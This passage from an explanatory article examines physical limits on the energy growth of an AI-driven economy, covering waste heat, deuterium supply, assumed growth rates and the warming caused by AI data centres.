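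If a civilisation stayed on Earth, waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable long before fusion used up the deuterium. Even at 100 times present power use, which would already cause serious warming, the deuterium would last about 250 million years.

The weakest part of the calculation is the growth rate of 15 percent a year. The electricity use of data centres has been growing at roughly that rate, but the formula applies it to all the energy people use, including fuel for cars, furnaces and central heating. Total energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1964. In 2025 data centres used less than 0.3 percent of the calculation's starting figure. If only their energy use grew by 15 percent a year, it would take about 100 years, instead of 60, for them to need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

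They would also have to grow three-millionfold without slowing down. Nachtrieb and Smith say that higher electricity prices, more efficient computers and a shortage of training data might slow AI's growth, but their formulas use a constant growth rate. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit from solar collection in space, which he and Nachtrieb call the "obvious next step".

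But 15 percent may be far too slow for an economy run by robots. If energy use doubled every 16 days, the fastest rate Binder calculates when factories and delays are included, it would reach 100 times the present level in about three and a half months. If it doubled once a year, that would take less than seven years. Either way, physical growth would then have to slow, move into space or rely on doing more with each watt.

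Waste heat limits how large a takeoff on Earth can become and how long its rapid phase can last, but it can't prevent one from starting. If the roughly 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2025 grew a thousandfold, they would use more power than humanity now uses for everything, but their heat would warm the Earth by about 0.05 °C, including climate feedbacks.
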